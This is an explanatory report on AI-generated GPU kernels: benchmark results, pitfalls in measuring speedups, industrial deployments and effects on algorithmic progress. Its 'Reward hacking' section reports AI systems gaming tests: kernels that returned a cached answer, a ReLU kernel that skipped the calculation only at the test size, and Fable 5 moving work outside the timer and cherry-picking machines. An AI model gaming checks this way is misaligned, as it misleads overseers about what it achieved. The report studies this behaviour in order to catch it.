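The first change made the comparison with PyTorch fairer. Tensor Cores can multiply 32-bit numbers much faster in a mode called TF32, which first shortens the numbers to 19 bits. A programmer can turn this mode on in PyTorch with one line of code, and most AI work loses little accuracy. KernelBench had left it off, so a new kernel could gain a large speedup over PyTorch just by using it.

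The second change was to check each kernel on more inputs. KernelBench drew its random inputs from between 0 and 1. The new test also ran each kernel on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and rejected any kernel that gave a wrong answer on any of the four sets. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models.

| Type of program | Average speedup, original rules | Average speedup, stricter rules | Share faster than PyTorch, stricter rules |
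|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37x | 0.90x | 52% |
| Short sequences | 1.67x | 0.85x | 65% |
| All 250 problems | 1.43x | 0.88x | 53% |

Most of the fall came from the fairer baseline. On short sequences of operations, turning on TF32 cut the average speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the extra inputs took off only another 3%. The extra inputs mattered more on single operations, where they alone cut the average from 1.37x to 1.17x. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 65% of the short sequences, but its average on them was below 1x because the margins were larger where its kernels were slower.

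None of the seven models matched PyTorch on average, but the test was harsh in two ways. Each model made five separate attempts without seeing any error messages or timings. Dai and colleagues' experiments with CUDA Agent showed that such feedback can turn a slow kernel into a fast one. The main test also used 32-bit numbers, while most AI systems now use 16 bits or fewer. In a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores automatically, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on short sequences, though PyTorch ran without its compiler, which would have fused many of the steps itself.

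### Comparisons with specialists' kernels

A harder test compares AI-written kernels with the ones that AI companies use. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks taken from well-tuned software for running and training language models, including FlashAttention. Each task has a specialist's kernel and a few sets of input sizes, with 85 sets in all. An AI agent had up to 350 turns to write, test and profile its own kernel for NVIDIA's B200, without seeing the specialist's code.

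Each agent attempted every task twice. The second time, it also received a written explanation of the specialist's design, covering the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques. In a separate run, the agent wrote its own design without help, and another language model graded that design against the specialist's.

| Model | Grade for its own design (out of 100) | Speed compared with specialists, no explanation | Speed compared with specialists, with explanation |
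|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 50% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 1.15 times as fast as the specialists' even without the explanation. Part of this lead may come from specialisation, because the agents could tune for exact input sizes they knew in advance, whereas a library has to work for many users. The percentages for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 reflect failures as well as speed, because each model failed some tasks and every failure lowered its score.

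GPT-5.6 Sol's designs earned nearly the same grade as GPT-6 Astra's, but its kernels ran at half the speed. This suggests that the two models differed mainly in their ability to turn a good design into fast code. But the explanations helped all five models, so none of them was finding every useful idea on its own.

One of the tasks also shows a weakness in judging kernels by the hardware bound. In Li and colleagues' example, Muon, a method for training AI models, transforms a 4,096-by-11,008 matrix in five rounds. The PyTorch version uses the full matrix in two multiplications per round, or ten in total. The specialist's version does most of its calculations on smaller square matrices and uses the full matrix in only four multiplications.

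NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench calculates its bound from the PyTorch version of a program. A kernel with a better algorithm can beat that bound, and the scoring formula then breaks down. Suppose the baseline takes 5 ms, the bound is 4 ms and a new kernel takes 2 ms:

score = 1 / (1 + (2 − 4) / (5 − 4)) = −1

The fastest kernel would thus receive a negative score. This happened to three models on the Muon task, including GPT-6 Astra, so Li and colleagues did not use the formula. Beating the bound therefore does not prove cheating.

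### Scientific code and other machines

Most tests use AI programs, which are a small part of the world's software. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software with 689 kernels, some from scientific programs for supercomputers. An agent can write code for ordinary processors or GPUs, and a separate program checks the code's output on inputs the agent has not seen.

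In the best case, agents' code ran 4.2 times as fast as the output of automatic parallelisers, tools that split a program's loops among many cores. The gains also carried over to a second machine, where 93–99% of the answers without device-specific code still worked. The kernels with the largest speedups on one machine mostly had the largest on the other.

Budanaz and colleagues compared agents with and without extra tools and instructions in 40 matched set-ups. Speed changed significantly in only two, although token use changed by as much as a factor of three. KernelPro's advice helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more, but the tasks and tools differ too much for a firm comparison. Before adding an aid, testers should check that it helps enough to justify the tokens it uses.

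*Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tests scientific code. Its benchmark, MSKernelBench, has 50 tasks, each in a 32-bit and a 16-bit version. Some use sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros and force a program to read from scattered places in memory. The paper's agent system, using o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, sped up most of the kernels and in a few cases matched or beat NVIDIA's libraries. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results probably understate what agents can now do with such code.

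### Why a speedup can mislead

A speedup depends on what the tester divides by. On D2K-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's kernels have three very different average speedups, depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | GPT-6 Astra's average speedup |
|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch version | about 48x |
| Claude Fable 5's first correct kernel | 2.7x |
| Specialist's kernel | 1.15x |

A headline speedup of 48x would be accurate, but a company that already runs the specialists' kernels would gain only 15%. MSKernelBench has a similar problem because some of its baselines come from teaching materials or from the researchers' own code. Its average speedups are useful for comparing AI systems, but they are a poor guide to how much faster a well-tuned program could become.

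How a tester averages the results matters almost as much. Suppose ten programs take one second each, and an AI system makes one of them 100 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is 10.9x. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten speedups together and takes the tenth root, is 1.58x. Running all ten programs now takes 9.01 seconds instead of 10, a speedup of 1.11x.

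The arithmetic and geometric means can differ even more in real results. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups for its system on KernelBench's short sequences, run on an A100, with an arithmetic mean of 22.2x and a geometric mean of 2.7x. Only 39% of the kernels were more than twice as fast as PyTorch, so those must have averaged over 50x to produce the higher mean. The geometric mean describes a typical kernel much better.

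Tests also differ in how they score failures. KernelBench-Verified leaves failed problems out of its average speedup, while D2K-Bench counts each one as a speedup of 0.5x. If a model fails a quarter of the problems and has a geometric mean speedup of 1.5x on the rest, the first rule gives 1.5x and the second gives 1.14x.

KernelBench tests each kernel at a single input size, so a kernel can be fast at that size and slow or wrong at others. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed because specialists also tune code for particular sizes. That is reasonable for a model whose matrix sizes never change, but the length of a user's text varies. MSKernelBench requires a kernel to work at several sizes, but it weights each size in proportion to the number of operations needed, so the largest dominates the score. For standard multiplication of square matrices with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 rows, the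 weights are 1, 8 and 64, so the largest size makes up 88% of the score.

Numerical tolerance can hide errors. Two correct programs may round numbers differently, so a test has to accept small differences. For 32-bit programs, KernelBench-Verified accepts an output if:

|new output − reference output| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |reference output|

The rule works well for outputs around 1 but not for very small ones. Softmax, a standard step in language models, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For a list of 4,096 random numbers between 0 and 1, every share is below 0.0004. A kernel that wrote only zeros would therefore pass, even on the three extra sets of inputs, and somebody would have to read its code to notice. The tolerance also lets a kernel run faster by calculating less precisely, as some of the Stanford kernels of May 2025 did.

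A faster kernel may need more memory. GPT-5.5's kernels used more memory than PyTorch's in 28% of cases, which could reduce the number of users a server can handle.

Testing a kernel on its own can miss problems that appear in the full program. Zeng and colleagues describe a new convolution kernel that was much faster than the original when tested alone but made the full image model slower. In the separate test, both kernels had to fetch their inputs from main memory. Inside the model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were already in the cache and the new kernel's better way of fetching them did not help. Another kernel read past the end of its data, which did no harm in the separate test but could crash the full model.

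Timing the whole model avoids these problems, but the speedup still depends on the baseline. Zeng and colleagues used AI-written code to make a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 1.8 times as fast on an A100 and a small model of a newer type, Mamba, 22 times as fast. Both figures are relative to PyTorch without its compiler. Mamba's developers already offer hand-tuned kernels, and the AI-written code was only about as fast as those in several of the tests.

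Finally, a model may have seen the answer in its training data. Han and colleagues argue that the best-known optimisations for language models are so widely published that a good score may reflect recall. The research group Fulcrum found clear evidence of recall when it tested models on the CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could reproduce one past record-holder's entire solution from memory, and Claude Fable 5 could reproduce a later, faster one. If Fulcrum had started every model from a simple program, the test would largely have measured which solution each model had memorised.

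A model that recalls published optimisations is still useful to a company whose code lacks them. But recalling them is poor evidence that the model can find new speedups, which a lasting feedback loop would need.

### Reward hacking

Speed tests are prone to reward hacking because a program can get a fast time by skipping the calculation it is supposed to do. An early public example was the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Sakana said the system made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers soon found that some of the fastest kernels skipped the calculation. The test had left the reference program's answer in memory, and the kernels could return that answer instead. Sakana acknowledged the fault and revised its test. In a later comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the AI CUDA Engineer had a geometric mean speedup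 of 1.21x on KernelBench's short sequences.

More capable models have found less obvious shortcuts. ReLU, one of KernelBench's 100 single operations, replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so there was nothing to replace. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged and scored a 374x speedup. If the other 99 operations had matched PyTorch's speed, this kernel would have raised the arithmetic mean speedup to 4.7x and the geometric mean to 1.06x.

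The kernel took the shortcut only when the input was the size used in the test, and otherwise ran correct code. A tester who tried other sizes would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues caught the shortcut by keeping the input size the same and making the numbers negative.

After applying the stricter rules, the testers had two language models read all 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and reviewed the suspicious ones themselves. They found cheating in four, fewer than 1%. When they removed the test inputs from the instructions and had the models write those four kernels again, the cheating stopped. So, at least with the better checks in place, reward hacking inflated the KernelBench scores less than the weak baseline did.

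It had a larger effect on the CIFAR speedrun. The goal is to train a classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, as fast as possible on one A100. The record solution, from the company Hiverge, takes 1.98 seconds. Fulcrum gave each model five runs with a budget of 100 million tokens and no internet access.

Fable 5 was the only one of the three models to beat the record. Its solution trained first on images of 24 by 24 pixels, then 28 by 28, and used the full 32 by 32 only in the later stages. The smallest images have 44% fewer pixels than the full-size ones, so the early steps need much less compute. The technique was well known in contests with larger images, but no public CIFAR solution had used it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered it but did not try it.

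The test system's timings showed Fable 5 cutting training time by 22.0%. Fulcrum then removed every change that affected only the measurement from the best run, which left a real saving of 7.6%. The table shows how two of Fable's tricks would have made that saving look larger.

| Version | Training time (seconds) | Saving compared with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge's record | 1.978 | – |
| Fable 5's genuine improvements | 1.828 | 7.6% |
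| Data preparation moved to before the timer starts | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| Only the fastest machines used as well | 1.726 | 12.7% |

Fable also had the program wait 60 seconds before the timer started, which let the chip cool and run slightly faster, saving about 9 ms. In its messages, the model described only changes to the algorithm or the kernels as "genuine", but it still submitted the other changes. In several runs, the tricks began just after an automatic message told the model to keep working until its budget ran out, so the test's design may have encouraged them.

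The other two models' gains were also smaller than they looked. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on Hiverge's solution, so Fulcrum gave them an older one, and they appeared to cut its training time by about 23%. Fulcrum had lengthened the training schedule in that version so that it would reliably reach 94%, and most of the 23% came from shortening the schedule again.

After finding these problems, Fulcrum counted every solution's preparation time, used the same type of machine throughout, and timed the final versions 200 times instead of 4 to 16. This kind of checking is feasible for a small speedrun, but writing rules without loopholes is much harder for a long research project. Fulcrum expects the human effort to grow with the complexity of the task.

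### People and AI systems speeding up training together

Speedruns are also used in the safety testing of new models. METR (2026) included the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun among five tasks when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The task is a restricted form of a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this judgment mainly on the model's strong performance on the same speedrun and on information from Anthropic. Both assessments appear in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Anthropic could review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

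The contests and benchmarks mostly test AI systems working alone, but engineers usually work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on how much a better model helps. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes (further trains) an already trained model.

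Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours. METR calls this a 1.8x speedup. Random assignment strengthens the result, because the best engineers might otherwise have chosen the newer model and made it look more helpful than it was.

The 1.8x describes how fast the participants worked, and the difference in speed between the two groups' scripts could be much smaller. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group made the script 2.0 times as fast in the first four hours and only 2.1 times as fast by the end. A group that reached 2.1x after 4.4 hours would count as working 1.8 times as fast, even if its script never got any faster after that. The hours include only active human work, not time when a model was working on its own.

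The experiment compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI. It also used a single task, and a model could help much less when testing the work takes longer than timing a script.

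## What has been gained in working data centres

Google has run AI-designed optimisations in its data centres since about 2024. It reports savings of around 1% for whole systems, while AI-written kernels in tests often run 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the originals. Most of the difference arises because a faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a job (Amdahl's law). Some kernels that do well in tests also run slowly or crash in real software.

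### AlphaEvolve at Google

To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer supplies a description of the problem, a program that already solves it, even if slowly, and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each new version. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) explains that two of Google's Gemini models then rewrite the program. The faster model, Flash, produces many ideas, and the stronger one, Pro, produces more carefully considered ones. An evolutionary search chooses which versions to develop further.

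Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives these results for software:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain on that part | Gain on the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines | – | 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| A matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| A FlashAttention kernel | up to 32.5% faster | no figure |

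The first result is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are partly idle, so better combinations of jobs leave less capacity unused. The rule doesn't make individual programs faster, but it applies to Google's computing worldwide, so it probably saves more than the other two results. Google had been using it for over a year when it announced the result.

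The kernel result shows Amdahl's law at work. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, of its own running time. Since this cut the total by 1%:

kernel's share of training time = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5%

Google rounded the 1% saving, so the kernel's true share of training time could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter. Engineers have to keep finding other kernels to improve if they want to go on saving 1% at a time.

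A 1% saving is worth $10 million for every $1 billion a company spends on training. AlphaEvolve also cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. If an expert costs $10,000 a week, six weeks of work costs $60,000, which is small compared with the value of the computing saved on a kernel this important. The time saved matters more for less important kernels, which experts might otherwise never be assigned to optimise.

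The FlashAttention speedup is a best case, and Google DeepMind describes it as enabling future savings. If attention took 10% of a model's running time, making its kernel 1.325 times as fast would cut the total by about 2.5%.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. It had helped design TPU circuits and had also worked on Spanner, one of Google's main databases. Spanner rewrites stored data in the background to keep it in order, so it writes each piece of data several times. AlphaEvolve cut the amount of writing by 20%. It also suggested compiler changes that reduced the storage space used by software by nearly 9%, and in two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months.

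These gains are larger than 1%, but they are gains in different things. Writing less data reduces the load on storage but does not make database queries 20% faster, and smaller programs do not necessarily run faster. The update gives no new figure for the share of Google's computing that AlphaEvolve has recovered.

Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve, and some customers' gains are far larger. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. These are success stories from the company selling the product, so they probably overstate what a typical customer would gain. Gains of this size are still plausible, because most companies have put much less work into their code than Google has into Gemini's.

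### Thousands of small edits to ordinary code

Google's other large deployment, ECO, searches billions of lines of code for known kinds of waste in ordinary server programs. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025) note in *ECO* that a large share of the processor time in Google's data centres goes to programs that are each too small to justify an expert's attention.

ECO starts from about 55,000 past code changes that made programs faster. Many fix simple mistakes, such as copying data that the program could read in place or looking up the same item twice. Another common mistake is adding items to a list one at a time without first reserving space, so the computer has to keep moving the list to a larger area of memory.

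A profiler samples Google's running programs to find the functions that use the most processor time, and ECO searches those functions for code that resembles the old mistakes. This narrows the search to about 10 million candidates. A language model then writes a fix, automatic tests check it, and the model reviews its own work against a list of common errors. The engineers responsible for the code decide whether to accept the fix. If they do, the profiler later checks whether it has slowed anything down.

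Google's engineers have accepted over 6,400 of ECO's changes, covering more than 25,000 lines of code. Fewer than 0.5% of the changes were later reversed. They save the equivalent of several hundred thousand "normalised cores", a standard unit of processing power for comparing old and new machines. Google keeps the size of its fleet secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what percentage of the fleet's processing power this represents.

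The acceptance rate depended heavily on the kind of fix. The table leaves out a few rare outcomes.

| What happened to ECO's edit | Unnecessary copies | Repeated look-ups | Lists without reserved space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer accepted it without discussion | 40% | 5% | 41% |
| Engineer accepted it after discussion | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Automatic checks rejected it | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Engineer rejected it | 36% | 47% | 23% |

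Fixing repeated look-ups often means reorganising a longer piece of code, and the model's edits sometimes changed how the program behaved in unusual cases. Engineers rejected about three quarters of the look-up edits that reached them, compared with 29% of the list edits.

Some of the rejections were mistakes. In one case, an engineer rejected a correct edit that reserved space for two items, although a later line in the same program required exactly two. In another, an engineer replaced ECO's correct fix with one that greatly increased processor use until Google reversed it.

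ECO's savings came from covering much more code than experts could, so its edits did not have to be better than theirs. In a small test on code with an unnecessary copy, a human expert made the program 3.59 times as fast, while the median AI edit made almost no difference. The evaluations used Gemini Pro 1.0, a model far behind those of late 2026. Lin and colleagues calculate that generating 10,000 edits would cost about $3,000 in model fees, even at the prices of a much newer model.

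This waste, spread thinly over much software, is the kind that Leiserson and colleagues had in mind in 2020. ECO's results also fit their prediction of diminishing returns: it has already fixed many simple cases, and those that remain tend to need larger changes and produce more false alarms.

### Meta's kernels for three kinds of chip

Meta needs kernels for several kinds of chip, because it runs its advertising models on NVIDIA and AMD chips as well as its own MTIA chips. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system that writes kernels for all three. The company uses the system on production models and reports speedups of up to 17x over PyTorch, with development time cut from weeks to hours. The 17x figure is the best case against a general-purpose baseline, so the typical gain is smaller.

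Sometimes the main benefit is having a kernel at all. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data. If one of these lacks an MTIA kernel, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers with ordinary processors and send the results over the network. For one model, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds without the extra servers and within 97 milliseconds with them. The limit for such requests is about 100 milliseconds. Even a slow kernel for a minor operation could therefore be worth more than a faster matrix multiplication if it makes the extra servers unnecessary.

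Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip. At that rate, 200 operations on three types of chip would take 23 to 92 years of work. Language models have been trained on little or no code for MTIA, Meta's own chip, so KernelEvolve gives them information about it from its own knowledge base. On a separate test of 160 standard PyTorch operations, KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all three platforms.

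Other companies are building similar systems. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, says in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) that its agents generate and check kernels used to run models. "Extreme" is the vendor's own description of the efficiency.

### How AI-written kernels do on real workloads

Companies tend to publicise their successes, so independent tests on real workloads are a useful check. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good test scores routinely do worse inside vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. Tests often use artificial inputs and a single GPU, and they simplify how a kernel connects to the rest of the program.

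In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from records of more than 10,000 chips in Alibaba's data centres. The test covers 30 operations and 440 input sizes. It weights each operation by the chip time it uses. The five operations with the most weight make up about 64% of the total, and one form of attention alone makes up 36%.

The best of six AI agents, running GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the maximum speed the hardware allows. On the median operation, its kernel ran at 0.85 times the speed of the one Alibaba already used. Claude Opus 4.7 came closer, at 0.99 times, but did worse on the operations that use the most chip time. Its kernels reached 21% of the hardware maximum on the median memory-bound operation but only 0.9% on the median compute-bound one, where a kernel has to keep the matrix units busy.

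The test was deliberately unfamiliar, requiring agents to write code for a non-NVIDIA chip in FlyDSL, a language that barely appears in their training data. Some avoided writing FlyDSL by calling existing PyTorch or vendor code. Qwen3.7-Max gave correct answers in 85% of cases, but its FlyDSL code accounted for only 44% of the running time.

Results improved sharply when the agents could profile their kernels, revise them repeatedly and consult a library of 298 reference kernels and 244 documents. The table compares the speed of the agents' kernels with that of the production kernels on three operations.

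| Operation | Opus 4.7 alone | Opus 4.7 with help | Qwen3.7-Max alone | Qwen3.7-Max with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over a long text | 0.78x | 1.17x | 0.17x | 1.11x |
| Attention while generating text | 0.71x | 1.27x | 0.10x | 1.06x |
| State update in a newer type of attention | 0.04x | 1.31x | 0.03x | 1.20x |

Even a weaker model beat the deployed code when it had good tools and examples. But Yang and colleagues tested only one input size for each operation and timed each kernel in a single run. The long-text example also had an awkward size, for which the production kernel reached only 36% of the hardware bound. For the state update, the agent adapted a FlyDSL kernel for the same operation that was already in the library. The results show that agents can tune and adapt expert code for a company's own workload, but are weaker evidence that agents can invent new methods.

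### How much of a job the new kernels can reach

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) measures the other quantity in Amdahl's law, the share of running time that a better kernel could affect. It profiles several models on A100 chips and separates time spent in highly tuned code, such as NVIDIA's matrix library and FlashAttention, from time spent in simpler operations that AI-written kernels could plausibly improve.

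| Job | Time in highly tuned kernels | Time AI-written kernels could improve | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a 70-billion-parameter language model | 86% | 9% | 1.3% |
| Training a 14-billion-parameter language model | 64% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Running a 14-billion-parameter language model | 80% | 17% | 2.5% |
| Training a recommendation model | 33% | 42% | 6.2% |
| Running a recommendation model | 37% | 58% | 8.6% |

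To get the last column, they multiplied the share of time that could improve by the proportion of AI-written kernels that beat PyTorch and by the time a typical winning kernel saved. For the last row:

saving = 0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552) = 8.6%

The 41.7% success rate and 1.552x speedup come from 12 recommendation tasks, so they are probably too high for language models. For general KernelBench operations, the study uses a 37% success rate and a median speedup of 1.235x. With these figures, the three language-model savings fall to between 0.6% and 1.2%, close to AlphaEvolve's 1%.

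Recommendation models have more to gain because they spend much of their time looking up stored data, an operation that engineers have tuned less. In one case, an AI-written kernel combined eight separate look-ups and ran 6.9 times as fast. This helps explain why Meta, which runs recommendation models on a huge scale, has invested in generating kernels automatically.

The estimates assume that AI cannot improve the highly tuned kernels. That was reasonable for GPT-5.6, the best model in the study, but is less safe for newer models. GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 1.15 times as fast as specialists' on D2K-Bench. The same speedup on all the highly tuned kernels in the 70-billion-parameter model would cut its running time by 11%. A company whose kernels have to handle many input sizes would gain less, but the 1% limit is not permanent.

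### Speedups for whole models

The LLM4LLM system installs each new kernel in the complete model and keeps it only if the model gets faster, so it does not have to estimate the kernel's effect on the whole job. Zeng and colleagues report average speedups of 3.91x on the A100 and 6.98x on the H100 across ten language models.

These averages combine two groups of models with very different speedups. On the A100, the four Llama and Qwen models, which use ordinary attention, became about 2.2 times as fast on average. The four Mamba models, whose standard PyTorch code is much less efficient, became about 11 times as fast. The baseline is again PyTorch without its compiler, so companies that already use faster serving software would gain far less.

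The tests also ran each model on a single GPU, whereas a commercial service splits large models across several chips and constantly changes which users' requests it processes together. A kernel tuned for one mix of requests may not suit the next. For example, an attention kernel designed for long prompts may not help once the model starts generating its answer one token at a time.

### Success rates at OpenAI

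OpenAI estimates that AI agents working without human help succeeded on 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covers OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026).

The lower figure covers much of what performance engineers do at an AI company. Writing a kernel to a clear specification, as in D2K-Bench, is only part of this work, so the figure is compatible with GPT-6 Astra's results on that benchmark. Serving code also has to handle many users at once, move data between chips and fit into a large existing program. Testing all of that takes longer than timing one kernel. An agent that fails to finish alone may still save an engineer time, so the 25% understates how useful the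 agents are.

The agents are also improving quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If they improve as quickly on serving code, the 25% figure will soon be out of date.

### What slows adoption

A kernel must give correct answers for every input it might receive, and failures are often hard to notice. In 257 of the 683 failures that Yang and colleagues recorded, the code ran normally and returned results of the right size and format, but the numbers were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues treated a softmax kernel as their best result for two days before finding that its outputs added up to 384 instead of 1. The kernel had passed KernelBench's check.

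Engineers can reduce this risk by using a new kernel only for the input sizes they have tested and keeping the old code for everything else. But they then have to maintain two versions, and the program has to choose between them each time. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) lists other things a company needs before it can use AI-written kernels, including a precise specification, tests on realistic workloads and a quick way to return to the old version.

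Maintenance becomes harder as the number of specialised kernels grows. Meta has more than 8,000 kernels in Triton alone and uses at least five kernel languages. When a model or library changes, somebody has to check which kernels still work. Google sees the readable code of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule as an advantage, because engineers can predict what the rule will do and fix it if something goes wrong.

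Human review can cost far more than generating the code. Reviewing 10,000 edits at 15 minutes each would take an engineer 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, compared with $3,000 in model fees to generate them. Google spreads the reviews over so many engineers that it considers the extra load negligible. A smaller company might struggle to do the same, and a complicated GPU kernel takes much longer to review than a one-line change.

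New hardware can also make finished work obsolete. Meta says a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and often requires the company to redesign its kernels completely. If an expert takes eight weeks to tune a kernel for a chip that will be current for a year, 15% of that year has passed before the kernel is ready. An AI system that needs a few hours saves most of this time. The company still has to test and review the new kernels for each chip, and these steps take a larger share of the total time as writing the code gets faster.

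## Whether the gains speed up AI research

Google can use the computing power it saves on training for more research, so even a 1% saving could feed back into AI progress. The effect would be hard to see in published statistics. The usual measures of algorithmic progress don't include how fast code runs, and the best evidence that AI has sped up research combines every kind of help it gives, from writing code to planning experiments.

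### What the usual measures count

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as a fall in the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that number halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly 3x a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and got about 6x a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score and assumed that:

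ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra training helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The operations needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

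e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A small change in k changes this answer a lot. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The full range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

Estimates of catch-up progress are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the fewest operations any model has needed so far to reach each level of ability. That number fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages across the levels. A small model can catch up quickly by learning from a larger model's output, but the count leaves out the work of training the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way.

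Faster kernels would not change any of these figures. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, each of which peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The table compares faster kernels, which raise utilisation from 40% to 50%, with a better training method, which halves the number of operations.

| | Original run | Faster kernels | Better training method |
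|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Training time | 29 days | 23 days | 14 days |
| Cost of the chips | $13.9 million | $11.1 million | $6.9 million |
| Measured algorithmic progress | – | none | 2x |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about FlashAttention, which saves time and energy but doesn't change the paper's operation count.

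The developer might instead keep training for 29 days. With the faster kernels, the run would perform 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and anyone estimating trends would count the gain as growth in training compute. Performance engineering adds to measured algorithmic progress only indirectly, when faster code lets researchers test more ideas or makes a slow method practical.

### How much of the fall in costs faster code could explain

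Measures of cost do reflect gains from faster code. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That cost is mainly for running a finished model, so the estimate is not directly comparable with the 3x and 6x figures for training.

Many things lower that cost. Small models now match older large ones, chips do more work per dollar, and sellers may accept thinner profit margins. These causes multiply, so the share that belongs to faster code is:

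share = ln(yearly speedup from code) / ln(13)

| Yearly speedup from code | Share of a 13-fold fall | Fall left for other causes to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01x | 0.4% | 12.9x |
| 1.25x | 9% | 10.4x |
| 2x | 27% | 6.5x |
| 3x | 43% | 4.3x |

A 3x speedup in one year is possible when a chip is new, as NVIDIA's benchmark results for the H100 suggest, but later gains tend to be much smaller. A one-off speedup also explains less of the fall in costs over a longer period. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they fall about 2,200-fold in three years. On a log scale, a single 3x speedup would account for only 14% of that fall, and better chips, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year, would account for about 16%.

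In Epoch AI's own example, changes in the models have to account for even more of the fall in cost. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold fall. Code that ran three times as fast and 18 months of better chips would still leave a factor of about 140 to be explained by changes in the models.

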